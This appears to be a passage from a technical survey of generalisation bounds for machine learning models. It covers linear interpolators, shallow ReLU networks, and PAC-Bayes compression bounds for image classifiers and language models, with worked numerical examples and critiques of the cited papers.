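One can also classify by fitting a regression to labels of +1 and −1 and taking the sign of the prediction. If every training point is a support vector, the hard-margin SVM and the minimum-norm interpolator of these labels are the same. *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* (2020) studies this case with Gaussian features and finds that the classical margin bounds are uninformative there.

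For example, suppose the single signal feature is +1 or −1, the label equals it except for a 10 per cent chance of a flip, and there are many junk features with a total variance T that is large but far below n. The minimum-norm interpolator gives the signal a weight of about 0.8. Its classification error on fresh inputs is 0.1, the lowest possible. Every training point has a margin of exactly 1 and is a support vector.

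The squared norm of the weights is about 0.36n/T and the squared length of an input is about T. The Rademacher margin term for SVMs, 2BR/√n, is therefore 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 for every large n, so the bound is vacuous. With the same norm, the formula for interpolators, B²Tr(Σ)/n, gives 0.36, which is the predictor's actual squared error (1 − 0.8² = 0.36). A misclassified example has a squared error of at least 1, so the classification error is at most 0.36.

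This second route does not always work. If T is 100 times n, the signal weight falls to about 0.008. With enough junk features, the classification error stays at 0.1, the lowest possible, but the squared error is 0.99, about the same as for always predicting zero. *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* identifies a regime in which an interpolator classifies well despite failing at regression, so even a tight bound on its squared error cannot explain its success as a classifier.

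### In which sense the bounds are tight

For squared error, the bound B²Tr(Σ)/n is tight for minimum-norm linear models when the inputs are Gaussian, with a few strong directions and far more weak directions than examples. If B is the norm of the learned predictor ŵ, the ratio of the bound to the actual error tends to 1. In the junk-feature problem, the bound is also tight in the worst case, since interpolators with α times the minimum norm can have an error of α²σ². Both results require the class to contain only interpolators. The standard two-sided bound over the norm ball diverges on the same data, even though the estimate of the ball's Rademacher complexity is nearly exact.

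Defenders can fairly cite this as a case in which a small norm explains why a model generalises after fitting noise. The guarantee covers every low-norm interpolator, so it does not depend on any special property of the one gradient descent finds. It has not been proved for general non-Gaussian data, and Koehler and colleagues describe applying the method to deep neural networks as a remaining challenge.

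## How tight are the bounds for shallow networks?

Neural networks with one hidden layer are the natural next case after linear models. Their output is

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^m v_j\,\phi(\langle w_j, x\rangle),$$

where m is the width, $w_j$ holds the incoming weights of hidden unit j, $v_j$ is its outgoing weight and φ is the ReLU. Researchers call such networks shallow or two-layer. If the output were linear in all the weights, the bounds for support vector machines would carry over directly. It is not, but a simple rescaling brings the network close to that form.

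### A weighted sum of unit-norm neurons

Doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weight leaves the network's output unchanged, because φ(2z) = 2φ(z). One can therefore shrink or stretch every $w_j$ to length 1 and move its original length into the outgoing weight:

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^m v_j\|w_j\|\,\phi(\langle u_j, x\rangle), \qquad u_j = \frac{w_j}{\|w_j\|}.$$

The network is now a weighted sum of unit-norm neurons. The sizes of the weights in this sum add up to the path norm, $P = \sum_j |v_j|\|w_j\|$. Ma, Lin and Wang (2021), in *Machine Learning Theory*, prove that the networks with path norm at most P have Rademacher complexity at most $2PR/\sqrt n$ on inputs of length at most R, whatever the width. The proof has three steps:

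1. The network's correlation with the random signs is a weighted sum of the correlations of its neurons. It is at most P times the largest value of $\frac1n|\sum_i\sigma_i\phi(\langle u,x_i\rangle)|$ over all unit vectors u.
2. As in the peeling proof for deep networks, removing the absolute value costs at most a factor of 2, and the contraction lemma removes φ.
3. What remains is the complexity of linear functions with weight norm 1, which is at most $R/\sqrt n$.

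The width drops out of the bound in the first step, because many neurons with a total weight of P can't match the signs better than the best single neuron with weight P. The bound is also tight for the class to within a factor of 5.7 when all inputs have length R. The class includes every single neuron with weight P or −P, so the one-unit argument used earlier for deep networks gives a complexity of at least $PR/(2\sqrt2\sqrt n)$ for such inputs.

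With the ramp loss, the margin bound has a complexity term of $4PR/(\gamma\sqrt n)$. For $n = 10{,}000$ inputs of length $R = 1$, a path norm of $P = 1$ and a margin of $\gamma = 0.1$, this term is 0.4, twice the value for an SVM with the same numbers.

Weight decay keeps the path norm small because the penalty on one unit, $\frac12(v^2 + \|w\|^2)$, is at least $|v|\|w\|$, with equality when $|v| = \|w\|$. A unit with $v = 8$ and $\|w\| = 2$ has a penalty of 34, but rescaling both to 4 lowers it to 16 without changing the output. Among networks that fit the data with margin 1, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights therefore also has the smallest path norm. Vardi and colleagues cite proofs that gradient methods on the logistic loss tend towards small squared weights even without a penalty.

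Ma and colleagues also show that extra width can't worsen the bound for the best network. Let γ\* be the largest margin that a network with path norm 1 can achieve on the training set. Adding a unit with zero weights doesn't change the network's output, so γ\* never falls as the width grows, and it stops rising at n + 1 units. In the limit of infinite width, the network is an SVM with one feature φ(⟨u, x⟩) for every direction u. This SVM constrains the sum of the absolute weights instead of their Euclidean length, so the kernel trick does not apply to it.

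### Which norm of the hidden layer is enough?

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the path norm is at most ‖v‖ times the Frobenius norm of the hidden layer's weight matrix W, so limiting these two norms gives a bound that does not depend on the width. Vardi and colleagues extended this result from the ReLU to every activation function with a bounded slope that is zero at zero, though their bound has extra logarithmic factors. It is tight apart from those factors, because with a linear activation the class includes ordinary linear predictors of the same norm.

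Limiting only the spectral norm is not enough. The earlier example by Golowich and colleagues left this open for ordinary ReLU networks with a single output, and Vardi and colleagues settled it. Suppose ‖v‖ ≤ b, the spectral norm of W is at most s, and the input space has enough dimensions. For small enough ε, such networks can realise every labelling, with margin ε, of a number of points proportional to

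$$\frac{b^2 s^2 R^2 m}{\epsilon^2}.$$

Without the factor m, this would be the figure for linear predictors. Because of that factor, the sample size needed for learning grows in proportion to the width.

A random matrix shows where the extra factor comes from. In a square matrix with $m$ = 10,000 rows and entries of $\pm1/\sqrt m$ = ±0.01 with random signs, the entries largely cancel, so the spectral norm is about 2. Taking the absolute value of every entry removes the cancellation and raises the spectral norm to $\sqrt m$ = 100. An activation function with a kink at zero can have the same effect on the hidden layer's outputs. The Frobenius norm is 100 before and after, so it is already large enough to cover this increase.

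The kink in the activation function matters, since Vardi and colleagues proved that the spectral norm is sufficient for very smooth activation functions, including polynomials. They proved the same for certain convolutional networks.

### Distance from initialisation

The initial weights can dominate the path norm. Kaiming initialisation, a standard scheme, usually gives each weight a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to its layer. With $m$ hidden units, the path norm then starts at about $1.6\sqrt m$, which is 13 for $m = 64$ and 820 for $m = 262{,}144$. These random weights contain no information about the data, so a bound should not have to depend on them.

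*Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Li and colleagues, 2018) measured how shallow networks trained on CIFAR-10 change with width. As the width $m$ grew, the Frobenius norm of the hidden layer eventually rose, but the layer's distance from initialisation fell. The trained weight vectors were almost perpendicular to their initial values in small networks and almost aligned with them in large ones. A typical unit's outgoing weight and its distance from initialisation both shrank faster than $1/\sqrt m$. Test error also fell with width, so these two quantities at least changed in the same direction as the error.

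Neyshabur and colleagues proved an upper bound that multiplies each unit's outgoing weight by the distance its incoming weights moved during training, sums these products, and adds a term for the initial weights. They also proved a matching lower bound on the Rademacher complexity. But the upper bound holds only if the limits on every unit are chosen before training. Allowing for all possible limits adds a term of about $\sqrt{m/n}$, where $m$ is the number of units and $n$ the number of training examples. This term exceeds 1 when there are more units than examples, though they thought it might be an artefact of the proof.

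For a linear predictor, the centre of the ball of allowed weights doesn't affect the Rademacher complexity, because the centre's output is fixed and averages to zero against the random signs. In *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks*, Roey Magen and Ohad Shamir showed that the centre can matter a great deal when the weights form a matrix. They studied functions f(Wx), where f is a fixed function with slope at most 1 that may combine all the entries of Wx, and W lies within Frobenius distance 1 of a reference matrix W₀. For any k, they found a class of this form that realises every labelling of k points with margin 1/4, although the spectral norm of W₀ is only about 0.71.

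In their construction, W₀ maps the i-th input to a code for the number i, and the change W − W₀ maps every input to a code for the list of all k labels. Then f uses the two codes to look up the i-th label. Since this works for any k, no finite number of examples is enough for a uniform guarantee that depends only on these norms.

A variant of this construction gives a problem that an algorithm can learn without uniform convergence. Magen and Shamir chose a convex f and treated it as the loss of a predictor with many outputs. The expected loss of one-pass SGD is then within $1/\sqrt n$ of the loss of the best matrix in the class, which is a gap of at most 0.01 for 10,000 examples. This holds for every distribution on inputs of length at most 1, whereas Nagarajan and Kolter's learner had to succeed on only one distribution. But for any sample size, if the matrices are large enough, some matrix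 in the class has very different losses on the training set and on fresh data. The number of outputs must grow exponentially with the sample size, so the example does not rule out uniform convergence for a predictor of fixed size and a large enough sample.

Ordinary networks allow better bounds because φ acts on each unit separately. For smooth φ of this kind, Magen and Shamir proved a bound that depends on the spectral norm of W₀ and the Frobenius distance from W₀, but not on the width. They left open the case of the ReLU, which is not smooth.

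### Very wide networks as kernel methods

Before training begins, one can sometimes calculate how far the weights will move. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) did this for shallow ReLU networks with fixed outgoing weights of $\pm1/\sqrt m$. Gradient descent trains the incoming weights on squared error, starting from small random values, and all inputs have length 1.

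If the network is wide enough, each unit moves so little that hardly any unit switches on or off for a training input. The network then behaves like a linear model whose features are fixed at initialisation, which makes it a kernel method. Its kernel matrix H has the entries

$$H_{ij} = \langle x_i,x_j\rangle\,\frac{\pi-\arccos\langle x_i,x_j\rangle}{2\pi},$$

the inner product of two inputs times the probability that a random unit is active on both. Training converges to the interpolator closest to the initial weights, at a distance of about $\sqrt{y^\top H^{-1}y}$, where y is the list of labels. The networks within Frobenius distance B of the initial weights have complexity of about $B/\sqrt{2n}$. The factor $1/\sqrt2$ appears because only half the units are active on a typical input.

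For a loss between 0 and 1 with slope at most 1, the standard bound then gives a test loss of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,y^\top H^{-1}y}{n}}$$

plus a confidence term. The formula needs only the training data, not the trained weights.

A component of y with size a along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λ adds a²/λ to $y^\top H^{-1}y$. Arora and colleagues found that true labels in MNIST and CIFAR lie mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, while random labels spread almost evenly over all of them, so $y^\top H^{-1}y$ is smaller for true labels. Gradient descent also fits components with large eigenvalues first, which is why networks take longer to fit random labels.

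For random labels of ±1, the bound is vacuous, as it should be. The n eigenvalues of H average 1/2, so their reciprocals average at least 2. The quantity under the square root then averages at least 4, so the bound is typically around 2 or more. For labels given by a linear function ⟨β, x⟩ with ‖β‖ = 1, Arora and colleagues prove that $\sqrt{y^\top H^{-1}y}$ is at most 3, so the main term is at most 0.042 with 10,000 examples. For the fourth power of such a function, the main term is at most 0.17.

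They also trained networks on two classes of images from each data set while replacing a growing share of the labels with random ones. The bound rose with that share and nearly followed the trend of the test error. But even a little label noise makes the bound vacuous. If each label has a 10 per cent chance of being flipped, the random part of the labels has variance 0.36. By the same calculation, the quantity under the root averages at least 2 × 0.36 × 2 = 1.44 at every sample size. The square root of 1.44 is 1.2, the same value as for the SVM with junk features and the same noise.

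The required width is also far greater than that of networks used in practice. The convergence theorem that Arora and colleagues build on requires a width of at least order $n^6$ for $n$ training examples, or $10^{24}$ units for 10,000 examples. For networks of ordinary size, the formula is useful for predicting trends but is not a proven guarantee.

### The 2026 path-norm bound

Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, combined the path norm with distance from initialisation, and their bound does apply to networks of ordinary size. Their measure is

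$$P_0 = \sum_{j=1}^m |v_j|\,\|w_j - w_j^{(0)}\|,$$

where $w_j^{(0)}$ is the initial value of $w_j$. By Cauchy–Schwarz it is at most ‖v‖ times the Frobenius distance of the hidden layer from its start, and it can be much smaller. If all outgoing weights are $1/\sqrt m$ and training moves only one unit, it is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt m$, or 512 for 262,144 units.

The rescaling argument no longer works, because the change in a unit's output, $\phi(\langle w,x\rangle) - \phi(\langle w^{(0)},x\rangle)$, does not double when the unit moves twice as far. Lei and Xie therefore treat three parts of the network separately. The initial units with trained outgoing weights form a linear model on fixed features, and the units that have hardly moved contribute little in total. For the remaining units, they divide the change in output by the distance moved and sort the distances into ranges that double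 in size. Each pair of a unit and a range gives a class with complexity at most $2R/\sqrt n$, and taking the worst case over these classes adds a term containing $\sqrt{\ln m}$.

For inputs of length 1 and a single output, let b limit ‖v‖, let B limit the Frobenius distance from initialisation, and let $P_0$ now stand for its largest value in the class, which is bB. The upper bound is

$$\mathrm{Rad}_S \le \frac{b\,A}{\sqrt n} + \frac{P_0}{\sqrt n}\Big(2+\sqrt5 + c_m\sqrt\rho\Big).$$

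Here A² is the total squared output of the initial hidden units on a typical input. The number ρ is the share of the inputs' squared length that lies along their most common direction. The factor $c_m$ grows like $\sqrt{\ln m}$ and is about 7.8 for 64 units and 11.5 for 262,144.

Lei and Xie also prove that, for ReLU networks, the complexity is at least

$$\frac{b\,A}{2\sqrt2\,\sqrt n} \quad\text{and at least}\quad \frac{b\,(B-r_0)}{2\sqrt2\,\sqrt n},$$

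where r₀ is the length of the shortest initial weight vector and B must be at least r₀. The second lower bound comes from turning that one unit into an arbitrary neuron and switching off the rest.

The upper and lower bounds match up to a constant according to the abstract, but up to a logarithmic factor according to the conclusion. The conclusion is correct in general, because $c_m$ grows with the width and the lower bound has no such factor. If the inputs spread over many directions, ρ is small and the bounds differ only by a constant factor. At a width of 262,144 and for B much larger than r₀, the two estimates of the movement term differ by a factor between 12 and 45, depending on ρ. The lower bound does not apply to this term if training moves the hidden layer by less than r₀ in total, which is the case where measuring from initialisation helps most.

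### Experiments on digits and vehicles

Lei and Xie evaluated the bound with all its constants on two tasks: distinguishing 1s from 7s in MNIST and airplanes from automobiles in CIFAR-10. They scaled every image to length 1 and trained both layers by SGD with a learning rate of 0.001, momentum of 0.9 and batches of 256. They stopped training when the training error fell below 0.1 or after a fixed number of epochs.

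| | MNIST, 1 or 7 | CIFAR-10, airplane or automobile |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 13,007 | 10,000 |
| Widths | 64 to 262,144 | 64 to 131,072 |
| Longest training run | 20 epochs, about 1,000 steps | 50 epochs, about 2,000 steps |
| Bound on the gap at every width | below 1 | below 1 |
| Lowest value the formula allows | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Measured gap | not reported | not reported |

The widest MNIST network has about 268 million weights, more than 20,000 for each training example. Every earlier bound that Lei and Xie computed exceeded 1 in at least one setting. The bound based on the ordinary path norm, for example, exceeds 1 because it grows with width. With the initial values estimated above, it rises from about 0.5 at width 64 to 29 at width 262,144 before any training.

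The lowest values in the table come from the formula at 95 per cent confidence. To cover all possible norms, the bound adds 1 to each norm, so it stays above 0.12 on MNIST even for a network whose weights have not moved from their initial values. By the same calculation, a bound below 1 requires $P_0$ to be below about 12 on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10. The networks' weights therefore ended close to their initial values.

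Without measured gaps, these results show that the bound is non-vacuous but not that it is tight for the learned predictor. The bound limits the difference between training and test loss, where the loss is a ramp that falls to zero at a margin of 1. A guarantee on test error must also add the training loss. If the stopping rule uses the cross-entropy loss, the ramp loss is at most 0.15 when training stops. If it uses the share of misclassified images, the ramp loss could be much higher, because many correct answers may have small margins. Non-vacuous is also a weak standard here, because guessing has an error of about 0.5 on both tasks, so a total bound of 0.9 would not show that the network had learned anything.

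The bound may not stay below 1 for wider networks. Lei and Xie state that the size of the initial units' outputs, A, does not grow with the width m under Kaiming initialisation. This is true if the variance of the hidden weights shrinks as 1/m. If the variance is 2 divided by the number of pixels, as in the usual version, A grows as $\sqrt m$. The term for the initial units would then contribute about 0.68 at the largest MNIST width, and the whole bound would exceed 1 before the width doubled again.

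Both tasks are also easy, and training is short. It stops at a training error of 0.1, so a network doesn't have to fit unusual or mislabelled images. Fitting all of them would require larger weights, and the results for noisy labels suggest this could make the bound vacuous.

### Do the linear results carry over?

A linear predictor ⟨w, x⟩ is a shallow ReLU network with two units, because z = φ(z) − φ(−z). Its path norm is 2‖w‖. Therefore, whenever a margin bound fails for a linear model on some distribution, the path-norm bound fails for the equivalent shallow network. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, the complexity term is 1.9 in the linear bound and 7.5 in the path-norm bound at every sample size. The bounds for shallow networks, like those for linear models, are tight only on favourable data.

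In the XOR problem of Glasgow and colleagues, four ReLU units compute the correct rule with a path norm of 4 and a margin of 1. If the inputs contain only the signal, they have length 1, and the complexity term is $16/\sqrt n$. If they also contain noise of squared length $n/4$, spread over many other dimensions, the input length grows as $\sqrt n/2$, so the complexity term no longer shrinks as $n$ grows. The network's output doesn't depend on the noise, and it makes no errors in either case.

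The two spheres present an obstacle other than noise. They have no separate noise dimensions, and the experiments used up to 65 times as many examples as input dimensions, but the correct rule depends on the distance from the centre, which ReLU units can capture only with a large path norm. In 1,000 dimensions, the average output of a neuron of norm 1 differs by at most 0.0013 between the spheres of radius 1 and 1.1, so a network needs a path norm of at least about 1,600γ to average +γ on one sphere and −γ on the other.

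| Shallow ReLU network | Term in the path-norm bound | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier, any n | 7.5 | 0.00004 |
| XOR rule, signal only, n = 10,000 | 0.16 | 0 |
| XOR rule, noise of squared length n/4, large n | 8 | 0 |
| Two spheres, n = 65,536 | at least 26 | falls roughly as $n^{-0.5}$ |

The last row assumes similar margins on training and fresh points. Bringing the term below 1 would take about 44 million examples. With an outer radius of 2, where the trained network also classified the moved points correctly, the term is still about 4 at n = 65,536. The path-norm bound can therefore be vacuous even where the known counterexample to uniform convergence no longer applies.

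The successful and failed experiments also differ in training length. Lei and Xie used a margin of 1 and stopped after at most about 1,000 steps on MNIST, while Nagarajan and Kolter trained until nearly all examples had a margin of 10. A larger margin offsets larger weights in the bound if both grow at the same rate, but fitting the last difficult examples can make the weights grow faster than the margin. In Nagarajan and Kolter's MNIST experiments, the older norm-based bounds hardly fell as n grew, even for a network with one hidden layer.

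Weight decay can prevent unnecessary growth of the path norm, but it can't lower the path norm that a difficult rule needs for a given margin. For the network with the largest margin per unit of path norm, $\gamma^*$, the complexity term is $4R/(\gamma^*\sqrt n)$. With 10,000 inputs of length 1, this term is 0.1 or less only if $\gamma^*$ is at least 0.4. The data determine whether any shallow network can reach that value, whatever its width and however it is trained.

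## Which guarantees are non-vacuous for large networks, and do they avoid uniform convergence?

The smallest valid bounds for large networks come from two older methods. One is a union bound that gives models unequal weights, and the other, PAC-Bayes, extends that bound to random models. In most applications, both measure a model's complexity by the number of bits needed to specify it.

### A weighted union bound

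The ordinary union bound allows each of k models the same failure probability, δ/k, so it can't handle an infinite list. The weighted version gives every model h on a countable list a weight P(h) before anyone sees the data. The weights, known as the prior, add up to at most 1, and h is allowed a failure probability of P(h)δ. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, includes the short proof. By Hoeffding's inequality, the gap of one fixed model exceeds t with probability at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. Setting this equal to P(h)δ and solving for t gives each model its own allowance. The failure probabilities add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every h satisfies

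$$L(h) \le \hat L(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac1\delta}{2n}}.$$

A convenient prior assigns each model a weight based on its file size. There are $2^C$ possible files of C bits. If each has weight $2^{-C}/(C(C+1))$, the weights of all files of all lengths add up to 1. For a model stored in C bits, ln(1/P(h)) is then about C ln 2 + 2 ln C, where the second term arises because the length is not fixed in advance. The architecture and the program that reads the file must be chosen before the data are seen. Restricting the models to a countable list does not exclude any network that runs on a computer, because computers store weights with finite precision.

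### A digit classifier in 3,100 bits

Ordinary weight files are far too long for this bound to be non-vacuous. At 32 bits per weight, the penalty is below 1 only if there are more than 11 training examples per weight.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, therefore trained networks in compressed form. They wrote the weights as θ₀ + Aw, where θ₀ is the random initialisation, A is a fixed random matrix and w is a short vector. A random seed reproduces θ₀ and A, so the file only has to store w. For MNIST, w has 1,000 entries with seven possible values each, which takes at most 1,000 × log₂ 7, or 2,807 bits. The table of values and their frequencies takes another 182. The reported size is 0.38 KB, or about 3,113 bits. With 60,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, the penalty is

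$$\sqrt{\frac{3{,}113\ln 2 + 2\ln 3{,}113 + \ln 20}{120{,}000}} \approx 0.135.$$

The network's test error is therefore at most 13.5 percentage points above its training error. Lotfi and colleagues used a sharper inequality, due to Olivier Catoni, to bound the test error itself at 11.6 per cent. That bound implies a training error of about 4 per cent.

A Rademacher bound would also be non-vacuous here if the class contained every network described by a file of up to 3,113 bits, because Massart's lemma would make the bound's complexity term about 0.27. The advantage over norm-based bounds thus comes mainly from measuring networks by description length.

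The weighting gives each model its own penalty, whereas a Rademacher bound over a norm ball gives every network in the ball the same penalty, including any that fit random labels. Under the weighted bound, a network with a file 100 times as long has a penalty of 1.34 instead of 0.135, even if the architecture is the same. The nested norm classes described earlier work similarly, but use the radius instead of the file size. Both guarantees hold for all models at once, so they are still forms of uniform convergence, but with a penalty that varies between models.

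### Guarantees for a distribution over models

PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a distribution Q over models, which one may choose after seeing the data. The guarantee concerns the average error of a model drawn from Q. In David McAllester's version, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q} L(h) \le \mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\hat L(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(n/\delta) + 2}{2n-1}},$$

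where KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over models drawn from Q. If Q contains a single model, this is ln(1/P(h)), and the result is nearly the same as the weighted union bound.

The penalty is smaller when many models fit the data equally well. If $2^{1000}$ different files of 3,113 bits had the same training error on MNIST, choosing among them at random would save 1,000 bits and reduce the penalty from 0.135 to about 0.11. A continuous prior P gives any single weight vector probability zero, so Q has to be spread out to keep KL(Q‖P) finite.

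Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used this method in 2017 to compute the first non-vacuous bounds for deep networks whose weights are drawn from a distribution. Starting near a solution found by SGD, they minimised a version of the bound to find a distribution that covers a large region of low loss. On a two-class version of MNIST, their bound on the error was 16.1 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for random guessing. The guarantee covers the randomised network, not the one SGD returned.

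### Image classifiers

The table gives the 2022 bounds on test error, at 95 per cent confidence.

| Data set | Bound with a prior fixed before the data | Bound with a prior trained on part of the data | Error from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11.6% | 1.4% | 90% |
| FashionMNIST | 32.8% | 10.1% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 16.6% | 90% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.6% | 44.4% | 99% |
| ImageNet | 93.5% | 40.9% | 99.9% |

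The first column of bounds covers networks trained in compressed form. The CIFAR-10 network is 1.2 KB, and its size and bound together imply that it misclassifies about a third of its training images.

For the second column, Lotfi and colleagues trained a network on 50 or 80 per cent of the data, built the prior around it, and computed the bound on the remaining examples. The bound was tightest when they left the trained network unchanged, which makes it little more than an error rate on held-out data plus a confidence term. They conclude that such bounds do not explain generalisation, because all the learning took place before the bound applied. The bounds do show how loose the first column is. They put the test error of an uncompressed CIFAR-10 network at no more than 16.6 per cent, while the best guarantee from a prior fixed in advance is 58.2 per cent, and for a worse network.

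With random labels, the bound was 100 per cent at every degree of compression, and Lotfi and colleagues proved that it has to be large. A random label in ten classes carries 3.3 bits of information. A network that fits n such labels also encodes them, so its file must typically have at least about 3.3n bits, which makes the simple penalty at least 1.07. The true CIFAR-10 labels are far more compressible. They take up 20.3 KB uncompressed, but 8.6 KB when stored as a trained network plus corrections to its predictions.

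### Language models

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The usual loss is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave the actual next token. This loss has no upper limit, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) solved this problem by mixing a small share α of uniform guessing into the predictions. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and α = 0.1, the loss then varies by at most 19 bits, and the penalty is multiplied by this range. A bound on this loss is vacuous if it is no lower than the loss from uniform guessing.

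*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* treats each document as one example and bounds the loss of GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million weights, trained in compressed form. The bound is 12.12 bits per token and the validation loss is 10.53, so the bound is fairly tight for this model. But the compressed model often writes ungrammatical text. The same architecture trained normally has a validation loss of 4.35 and a vacuous bound of 70.76.

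*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) treats tokens, rather than documents, as data points. Tokens in a document are not independent, but the difference between each token's loss and its expected value given the preceding text has mean zero. Azuma's inequality extends Hoeffding's inequality to such sequences. With 1.2 trillion tokens, even a compressed model of several billion bits adds only a small penalty to the bound.

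The bound also applies to copies of Meta's LLaMA2 models that were rounded to about two bits per weight after training. It guarantees that the model's first choice is wrong for at most 47.5 per cent of tokens in the version with 7 billion weights and 58.3 per cent in the version with 70 billion. Assuming exactly two bits per weight, the penalties for file length make up about 6 and 20 percentage points of those figures, so the training errors are roughly 41 and 38 per cent. The larger model predicts better but has the worse guarantee because its file is ten times as long.

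These copies write good text, but the guarantee covers only contexts in the training data. It limits the average loss on next tokens drawn afresh after each of those contexts. Where a context allows only one continuation, a model can succeed by memorising it. Lotfi and colleagues reply that most contexts leave the next token quite uncertain. They also estimated the bounded quantity for GPT-2 models of different sizes and found a correlation of 97.9 per cent with accuracy on other tasks.

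More recent work looks for shorter descriptions of the network. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts the active features in a learned dictionary, about 24,000 for GPT-2 small, instead of the weights. With a calibration set of 200,000, the bound is 14.84 bits, which is below the 15.62 bits for guessing but well above the observed loss of 7.37. With a calibration set of 32,000, the bound is vacuous. For Gemma-2B, which has about two billion weights, the bound is 13.60 bits, compared with 17.97 for guessing and an observed loss of 6.43.

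A bound can also cover only the part of a system that is adapted to a task, such as the prompt. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) treats the prompt as the hypothesis and warns that an uninformative prior can make the bound vacuous on small samples. For example, if all prompts have equal weight, a prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has a penalty of about 1.05 with 100 examples. The paper uses more informative priors to obtain non-vacuous bounds.

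### Do these bounds resolve the puzzles?

Wilson, who co-wrote the three papers by Lotfi and colleagues, argues that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". Wilson uses simpler models to reproduce supposed puzzles such as the ability to fit noise, the benefits of extra weights, and double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as a model grows. For example, a polynomial of order 150 with a penalty that doubles with each higher power can fit pure noise, but it fits data with low powers when those are enough. Wilson calls this kind of preference a soft inductive bias, as opposed to a restriction that excludes complicated models altogether. A prior expresses the same preference, so a large model class is not a problem if training finds a model with high prior probability.

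The random-label results support this argument, because description length distinguishes the networks that learn from those that memorise. The 2022 experiments also suggest that noise in SGD is not essential. On MNIST, the best bound was 11.55 per cent with SGD and 11.20 per cent with gradient descent on the full training set.

The numerical evidence is weaker than Wilson suggests. Wilson cites the 16.6 per cent bound for CIFAR-10 to show that the bounds can be "surprisingly tight", but that bound used a prior trained on 80 per cent of the data. By the 2022 paper's argument, such a bound explains little, and the relevant figure is 58.2 per cent.

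Wilson also says that recent bounds often improve as models grow, citing *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), whose bounds describe how language models improve with size. The earlier papers give mixed evidence. In 2023, the bound fell only from 12.12 bits at 124 million weights to 12.01 at 849 million. In 2024, larger GPT-2 and LLaMA2 models had worse bounds. The best CIFAR-10 bound in 2022 came from a network with slightly more weights than examples.

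Label noise limits how tight these bounds can be. If each binary label has a 10 per cent chance of being flipped, the flips carry about 0.47 bits of information per example. A model that fits every label must contain that information, so its penalty is at least 0.40 at any sample size. A sharper formula for models with zero training error lowers this minimum to 0.28, which is still well above the lowest possible error of 0.10. These bounds can therefore show that such a model does better than guessing, but not that its overfitting is benign.

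### PAC-Bayes in Nagarajan and Kolter's example

The 2019 counterexample also limits PAC-Bayes bounds, because the inequality behind them is two-sided. Nagarajan and Kolter give the argument in their Appendix J. Let a and b be the average training and test errors under Q. With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

$$a\ln\frac ab + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b} \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2n/\delta)}{n-1}.$$

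In the worked linear example, the trained classifier has a test error of 0.00004 but misclassifies every point of its twin sample. If Q behaves like this classifier, then on the twin sample a is close to 1 and the left side is about ln(1/0.00004), or 10.1. The right side depends on Q and n but not on which sample is used, so it must be at least 10.1 on the original sample too. A single classifier therefore needs a description of at least about 14.6 bits per training example under any code chosen in advance, and the penalty in the weighted union bound is then about 2.25.

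A distribution that behaves differently from the classifier can have a smaller penalty, but one must then relate its error to the classifier's. One standard method adds the differences between their errors on training and fresh data, which leads to the minimum of about 0.22 given earlier. The other method requires the random model's margin errors to lie between the classifier's errors and its errors at a larger margin. This rules out accepting different behavior in return for a smaller penalty, and the bound is close to 1.

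A randomised or compressed model can have a small bound, but Nagarajan and Kolter list, as one of their criteria for explaining generalisation, that a bound apply to the unmodified network that SGD learned. The compressed GPT-2 of 2023 clearly fails this test, since its loss is more than twice that of the ordinary model. Wilson replies that compressed models often perform nearly as well as the originals, which is more plausible for the two-bit versions of LLaMA2 than for GPT-2.

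The 2022 paper leaves open whether a bound for a compressed network can be extended to the original. For classification, the original network's test error is at most the compressed network's test error plus the probability that the two disagree. One can estimate that probability from fresh unlabeled inputs, but the guarantee then depends on data beyond the training set.
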